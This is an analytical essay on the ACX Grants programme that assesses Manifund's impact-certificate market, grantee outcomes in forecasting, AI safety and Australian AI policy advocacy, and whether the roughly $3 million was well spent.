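These precautions are sensible, but they require someone to decide in advance whether an AI project is dangerous. The market was supposed to remove the need for that kind of judgment, and Alexander had sent these proposals to it partly because he found them hard to judge. Spotting a severe danger may be easier than ranking good proposals, in which case the screening would still be worthwhile.

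#### Projects that a year cannot settle

When Manifund advertised the market in *Invest in ACX Grants projects!*, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that some listings did not fit the theory behind impact markets. One applicant wanted money for a graduate degree, whose value might become clear in five or ten years. Another wanted to give away books, and the effect of that might still be unclear after twenty years. Investors in such projects would be predicting how a funder with much the same information would feel a year later.

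Manifund replied that a lot can happen in a year. The student might fail to get into graduate school, or might publish excellent research. The person with the books might disappear with the money or hand them out as planned. Manifund agreed that impact markets work best for projects where a year removes most of the uncertainty, and expected investors to prefer those projects.

The reply shows that a funder would mostly learn whether people did what they had promised. Under the 2024 pricing rule, that information is worth little when the promise is easy to keep. If the funder gives a book distribution a 95% chance of going ahead, the price after success is only about 5% above the advance grant. An investor gains almost nothing by studying the project carefully, and the funder still doesn't know whether the books do any good.

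#### What got funded

By spring 2024, investors had put about $50,000 in total into 12 projects, enough to give each the minimum its founders needed. Manifund counted $1.35 million in direct grants in the same round. For the AI safety applicants whom Alexander steered to the market, it was a poor substitute for a direct grant.

A question on the prediction site Manifold, Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*, followed some of the listings until the end of the year. Combined with Manifund's retrospective, it gives these results for projects related to AI safety or forecasting:

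| Listing | Reached its minimum? |
|---|---|
| First year of AI Safety Tokyo | yes |
| Public online Turing test, in which people try to tell AI from humans | yes |
| Videos on high-impact causes, including AI risk | yes |
| Copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* for students in Bangalore | yes |
| News through prediction markets | yes |
| Research on economic disruption caused by artificial general intelligence | no |

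The Bangalore project fits this list only loosely. Its book is fan fiction that, according to Munn, many people mention when asked how they became interested in AI alignment. The list is also incomplete, because the Manifold question left out projects that had already reached their minimum and those with no money or votes. The list lacks results for two other relevant listings, a test of language models' blind spots and a set of prediction markets on whether scientific findings would replicate.

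Investors showed less interest than Manifund had hoped. Halfway through, Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest, with money from the donor Anton Makiievskyi. With some extra funds, the volunteers allocated about $17,000, a third of what the 12 projects raised. They wrote thoughtful comments and mostly enjoyed themselves, but some found the valuations and auctions extremely confusing, and some disliked being asked to seek a profit from charity.

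Manifund also pointed out that Alexander had already funded the obviously good projects, so investors had to choose among the rest, which spanned unrelated fields. In its annual review, Manifund had scored its 2023 work on certificates 7 out of 10. A few months later it was less enthusiastic, and reported that it had still not found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions.

### Whether the retroactive funders paid

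There seems to be no public record of any of the five funders buying a 2024 certificate. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* describes a plan to send them progress reports at the end of 2024, after which they would value the projects and make offers. In October 2025, Alexander wrote that he had not "gotten to the impact certificates yet" and would announce them once they happened.

No such announcement appears to have followed. *Manifund*, an index of the blog's references to Manifund, runs to January 2026. Its last two entries, from Open Threads 404 and 416, concern payments to grantees and a meetup. Manifold's *Which of the following ACX Grants Impact Certificates will be bought back*, a prediction question about which certificates would sell at a profit, shows no outcome for any of them. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* page describes the funders as interested in giving prizes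 but lists none. A private purchase remains possible, but people who invested in 2024 can't count on being paid.

The delay also affects other investors, because a market like this can attract people seeking a profit only if they trust the funders to buy. If investors think there is only a 50% chance that a retroactive funder will buy, their expected return is halved, and to break even they need a project twice as likely to succeed as the funder believes. For the LTFF's conference, with its estimated 50% chance of success, they would break even only if success were certain.

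In *What happened to impact markets?* (2026), one of Manifund's founders concluded that the small tests "didn't pan out" because the complications were not worth it for such small sums. He still considers impact markets the best way known to coordinate charity on a large scale. But when he recently proposed a conference session on them, nobody signed up, although several of the idea's best-known supporters were there. A reader objected that most of the work such markets reward would have happened anyway, and that uncertain payments give people little reason to do more. The founder agreed that it might help to limit a market to a narrow group, such as graduates of one fellowship, though he thought this would start to resemble an ordinary prize.

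He suggests that founders set up companies instead of charities. As he explained in the replies to *What happened to impact markets*, small funders could then buy ordinary shares, and a large foundation could later pay the company a prize for good work or buy out the early investors. The law on shares already exists, so this wouldn't require a new kind of certificate. But much AI safety work is done by non-profits, which cannot sell shares. For them, he plans to start with demonstrations that use pretend money.

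## How the funded projects turned out

Alexander's direct grants are better documented than the certificates, though most of the information comes from the grantees. He has published two sets of updates on Astral Codex Ten. The first, from late 2022, covers the 2021 round after about a year. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, from June 2025, returns to the 2021 round and adds one-year results for the 2024 round. Both include two extra projects from 2021 that anonymous outside funders paid for.

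In 2022 the grantees rated their own progress out of 10, with 5 meaning about as well as expected. The average was 6.5. Of the 33 ratings Alexander published, 24 were above 5 and five were below. He thought applicants might have underestimated their chances, they might be exaggerating their progress, or things might really have gone better than expected. At least some grantees were frank. Nils Kraus, a neuroscience researcher who had not started his project, gave himself 1 and later returned the money.

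Grantees' ratings of their own projects were poor predictors of later results. Nathan Young gave himself a 6 for his work writing forecasting questions, which was on hold at the time. A team building software to check drug trial designs gave itself a 10 and later dropped the project. Growth Teams, which advises poor countries on economic growth, gave itself a 6, but by 2025 it reported contributing to 2,000 formal jobs in Rwanda.

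For the second set, Alexander recorded no update from 13 of the 40 projects in the 2021 round and four of the 33 in the 2024 round. Many grantees told him that his request had gone to their spam folder, so a missing update does not necessarily mean that the project failed. The share of missing updates is higher in AI safety and forecasting, where five of the 12 grants below (marked with an asterisk) have no update from the grantee in 2025. For those, Alexander relied on public information or his earlier notes.

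| Project | Round and amount | Late 2022 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, a prediction market | 2021, $20,000 | 9/10; about 300 daily users | over 150,000 markets created by users |
| Metaforecast, a search engine for forecasts | 2021, $10,000 | 8/10; hired a developer, who then left | online, occasionally maintained |
| Forecasting wiki | 2021, $5,000 | 4/10; stalled | online, not very active* |
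| Nathan Young's forecasting questions | 2021, $5,000 | 6/10; on hold | no news* |
| Forecasting for EU policymakers | 2024, $7,000 | – | original plan failed; grantee teaches workshops with a think tank |
| Computer science student's job interviews | 2021, $5,000 | 8/10; offer from a top university | professor leading AI safety research |
| Luca De Leo's start in AI safety | 2021, amount not published | 8/10; internship at an AI charity incubator | runs a university AI safety group* |
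| Nathan Ashby's lobbying in Australia | 2021, $90,000 | no rating; founded a policy institute | had become Good Ancestors |
| Good Ancestors | 2024, $65,000 | – | had given evidence on AI to the Senate |
| Apart Research | 2024, $59,000 | – | seemed in urgent need of money* |
| Conceptual Boundaries Workshop | 2024, $40,000 | – | workshop completed |
| Tarbell Fellowship for journalists | 2024, $32,000 | – | first class of seven fellows finished* |

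### Forecasting

Manifold is the clear success, though with a different product from the one Alexander funded. In 2021 Alexander described a cryptocurrency market where question writers would also settle their own questions and take a small cut of the trading. The founders soon switched to play money, raised $2.4 million and launched other ventures, including Manifund, a forecasting conference and a coworking space in San Francisco.

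Manifold later added real-money "sweepstakes" markets and then closed them. In a March 2025 letter to investors, it explained that few people had used them and that looser US regulation favoured established rivals such as Kalshi. By then the company had three people and planned to earn money from a job board and from forecasting tournaments for technology and finance firms. The site is still running. According to an older critique, *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, the site did worse in one ACX forecasting contest than a simple average of predictions from the same number of people.

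The other three forecasting projects from 2021 lost momentum. Metaforecast added dashboards that did not catch on, and Nuño Sempere, who runs it, now suggests another service may be better for the same data. Young won much larger grants for a platform that generates forecasting questions and, with Alexander's permission, set the original project aside. A small grant can pay someone to build a website, but someone then has to maintain it for years, so applicants with similar projects should explain who will do that.

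### AI safety

The two career grants look like good value. For $5,000, Alexander helped a student who became a professor of AI safety, although universities already paid part of the student's travel costs and he might have got the job anyway. De Leo told Alexander in 2022 that he was 90% sure filling in the ACX form was the most pivotal thing he would ever do. He is not a neutral judge, but because he was trying to enter the field from Argentina, he probably had fewer alternatives than a doctoral student at a top university.

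It is much harder to tell what the three intermediaries achieved with $131,000 from the 2024 round. The Conceptual Boundaries Workshop took place, but it already had funding when Alexander made the grant, and his follow-up names no project that the organisers funded with his $40,000. The Tarbell money was for a programme called Tarbell Voices, which Alexander could not find a year later, although the wider fellowship was preparing its second class. For Apart Research, he only linked to the organisation's own figures.

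Some grantees moved into AI safety after Alexander funded them for something else. Michael Sklar received $100,000 for drug trial software. His team made its method about ten million times more efficient, and US and European regulators encouraged the team to start using it as a supplementary analysis. After GPT-4 came out, the team decided that powerful AI was closer than it had thought. It became Confirm Labs and began studying attacks on language models and how the models work internally. Sklar and a colleague later worked at Anthropic. Another grantee, a political candidate who received $10,000, lost an election and then joined an AI policy think tank.

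Alexander almost always approves when grantees move into AI safety, but he still wonders what might have come of the original software. These moves are weak evidence that his grants helped AI safety, since Sklar says he moved because of GPT-4.

### Good Ancestors and Australian policy

In 2021 Alexander paid Ashby, an Australian political operative who commented on the blog, for a year of his time, and admitted he had no idea yet what to do with him. Ashby's group later became Good Ancestors under Greg Sadler. A further $65,000 in 2025 brought total funding for the Australian work to $220,000.

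Alexander credits Good Ancestors with getting the Australian government to sign an international declaration on AI safety and to work with organisations concerned about existential risk. He thinks this alone justifies a substantial part of the cost of all ACX Grants. He does not name the declaration or explain how he knows the government would not have signed it otherwise.

Australia's AI Safety Institute is easier to check, because Good Ancestors campaigned for it in public. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate inquiry on adopting AI* describes its proposal for a body that would evaluate advanced AI, drive research and work with foreign counterparts. Sadler's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* warned that Australia was running out of time to influence the technology. The government announced an institute in November 2025, and the industry minister, Tim Ayres, listed tasks much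 like those Good Ancestors had proposed. But Britain already had such an institute, so other campaigners would probably have proposed something similar.

The timing also weakens the claim. At a press conference with Ayres, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the government was delivering on a promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. That summit took place in May, about three months after Alexander announced his second grant. Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) made the economic case for an institute eight months after the promise. The submission could help hold the government to its promise, but came too late to prompt it.

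Other groups claimed some of the credit. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute* describes years of advocacy by experts, industry bodies and politicians. ATSE, Australia's academy of technological sciences and engineering, pointed out in *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025) that it had recommended an institute in a report published a week earlier. UNICEF Australia had also been urging the government to act.

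One of Good Ancestors' smaller claims is also doubtful. It told Alexander that it was the only nonprofit to give oral evidence to the Senate's AI inquiry, but according to Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young presents to Senate committee* (2024), the institute's chief executive spoke to the same committee for 45 minutes. Gradient Institute seems to be a nonprofit. If it is, the claim is wrong unless Good Ancestors meant only its own hearing.

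Australian policy has kept moving in the direction Good Ancestors wanted. In a speech on AI safety, Charlton argued for responding to some risks before the evidence is complete. In November 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, proposed AI safety mandates, which academics discuss in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026). Good Ancestors was probably one of several groups pushing a government that was already willing to act. Even a small share of the credit might justify the $220,000, but it would take a far larger share to justify much of the whole programme's cost.

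### The 2025 grantees

The 2025 grants are too recent for either set of updates, but Alexander described each winner's plans. Simon Chen's forecasting project ($25,000) should be the easiest to judge. He is combining language models according to their past accuracy and hopes to win forecasting tournaments. Charlie Molthrop ($5,000) is designing simpler displays for prediction markets. Sempere's team, Sentinel ($50,000), would have to show that it spotted a disaster early and that somebody responded better as a result.

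Adam Morris ($15,000) plans to test whether language models can explain their own decisions accurately, and then train them to do it better. David Rozado ($50,000) is measuring whether chatbots judge a study's methods differently depending on which political side its results favour. Aaron Silverbook ($5,000) can easily show that he has produced his novels about well-behaved AI, but they can affect AI systems only if developers train on them. Alexander was still working on how to arrange that. Bengusu Ozcan ($30,000) presents AI scenarios to European policymakers, and her influence will be as hard to isolate as Good Ancestors'.

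### What Alexander learned

The advocacy groups impressed Alexander most. Besides Good Ancestors, he mentioned the Coalition to Modify NOTA, which wants tax credits for people who donate a kidney to a stranger. In June 2025, thinly traded prediction markets put its bill's chance of passing at 45%. By October, they put the chance of it passing that year at 25%. But he worried that lobbyists may just be better than scientists at sounding successful, and that politicians encourage people without changing policy. Some grantmakers had also told him that one apparently excellent lobbying group might have done net harm by taking attention away from better ones.

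Alexander was disappointed that applicants with conventional credentials usually did better than small start-ups, although Manifold is an obvious exception. One of the credentialed applicants was Innovate Animal Ag, whose founder had been to Yale and worked at Google, and which already had money from Open Philanthropy. It later helped bring to the US a technology that identifies male chicks before they hatch, so that farms need not kill them afterwards. Alexander could not decide whether such a well-connected group had really needed his grant, though it did seem short of money, or whether he just found it boring to fund obviously good projects.

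Speed seemed to predict success, though Alexander admitted that he sometimes takes a week or two to answer emails himself. He once asked two or three teams about something he needed, and the Manifold team had built it and was pressing him to launch a trial before some of the others had replied. Clear writers also seemed more likely to succeed than people who were hard to understand, which he admitted was a self-serving conclusion for a blogger.

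Both patterns may partly reflect who keeps Alexander informed. He had missed that a project he funded to replicate psychology papers had been running for years, had tested 11 papers and had been covered in Vox. He could therefore miss less visible successes too, and grantees who write quickly and well will look better than they are.

His doubts about how a project would produce results were more reliable. When he liked an idea but expected it to stall at an interesting halfway point, it almost always did. The forecasting wiki fits this description. He added that such projects might still have done good in ways that are hard to measure.

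### Whether the $3 million was well spent

The first two rounds cost about $3 million. As a rough check, Alexander valued the start-ups among his grantees at $50 million and assumed that an early investor would typically own 5%, worth $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to start-ups. If the other four-fifths did equally well, they would be worth four times as much, or $10 million.

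His figures for Valuebase, a land valuation company that grew out of a $55,000 grant, are inconsistent. In the main text he says it is worth $14 million, but in a footnote he writes that it raised $14 million, which suggests a valuation in the "mid 9 digits". That would be hundreds of millions of dollars, yet he puts the total for all the start-ups at $50 million to $100 million and calls Manifold, at $22 million, the most valuable. He may have meant eight digits. The third company, Highway Pharmaceuticals, was worth $5 million.

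Manifold's $22 million valuation is old, and Alexander acknowledges that the company has struggled to find revenue. The 5% stake is also high, since Manifold's $20,000 grant would have bought 0.4% of the company at a $5 million valuation. The table shows how the result changes, with Valuebase valued at $14 million in every row after the first.

| Assumptions | Value of start-ups | ACX's notional stake | Charities, at four times that | Total |
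|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's figures | $50 million | $2.5 million | $10 million | $12.5 million |
| Valuebase at $14 million | $41 million | $2.1 million | $8.2 million | $10.3 million |
| Manifold worth nothing | $19 million | $1 million | $3.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Manifold at $22 million, but grants buy shares at a $5 million valuation | $41 million | $0.3 million | $1 million | $1.3 million |

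The programme loses money in the last row. A $5 million valuation may be too high for companies as young as these were in 2021, but an investor paying $20,000 for 5% of Manifold would have valued it at only $400,000.

Most of each total comes from the assumption that charities did as well as start-ups. On Alexander's figures, the charities need to do only 5% as well as the start-ups for the total to reach $3 million. If Manifold is worth nothing, the figure rises to 54%. There is no obvious way to compare the two, because a company's price reflects what investors expect to earn, and a charity can do a lot of good without earning anything. Alexander treated the calculation as a sanity check.

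Alexander also reported that one grantee had improved conditions for 30 million farmed fish and that another, which trains health workers in Nigeria, had saved between a few dozen and a few hundred lives. By GiveWell's estimate, the same $3 million spent on malaria nets would have saved about 600 lives. He also listed instant-runoff voting in Seattle, although the grantee had campaigned for a different system and the city council added instant-runoff as a rival proposal. Alexander did not think the results clearly justified continuing, but he was leaning towards it, and he opened the 2025 round soon afterwards.

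### Follow-on funding and what would have happened anyway

Many grantees later raised much more than Alexander had given them. By late 2022 the group developing the deworming drug had received $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy, and Legal Impact for Chickens, which sues factory farms, had raised $800,000. Together with Manifold's $2.4 million, these sums came to nearly three times the cost of the 2021 round. Several others, including Sklar, received grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. Alexander thought attracting this money might have been the programme's most important result. FTX collapsed in November 2022, so later grantees could not rely on it.

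Alexander's endorsement probably brought in some of that money, since exposure on the blog also brought some grantees employees or expert advisers. But the other funders could have backed the same projects without him, for the same reasons he did. Manifold's founders already had a test version of their site online when he chose them. Emergent Ventures, another small-grants programme, had funded a Nigerian researcher before he did, and he gave it much of the credit. A later grant may also take money from another good project, in which case the amount raised overstates the increase in good work.

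Nobody has compared the winners with similar applicants who were turned down. Alexander could start with the 2021 round, since about 500 applicants let him publish their proposals, and check what those who narrowly missed out have done and how much money they have raised since. The winners probably had somewhat better proposals, so this comparison would tend to make the programme look more effective than it was. In a future round, he could avoid this bias by choosing at random among the proposals that are good enough, as one of his readers suggested.
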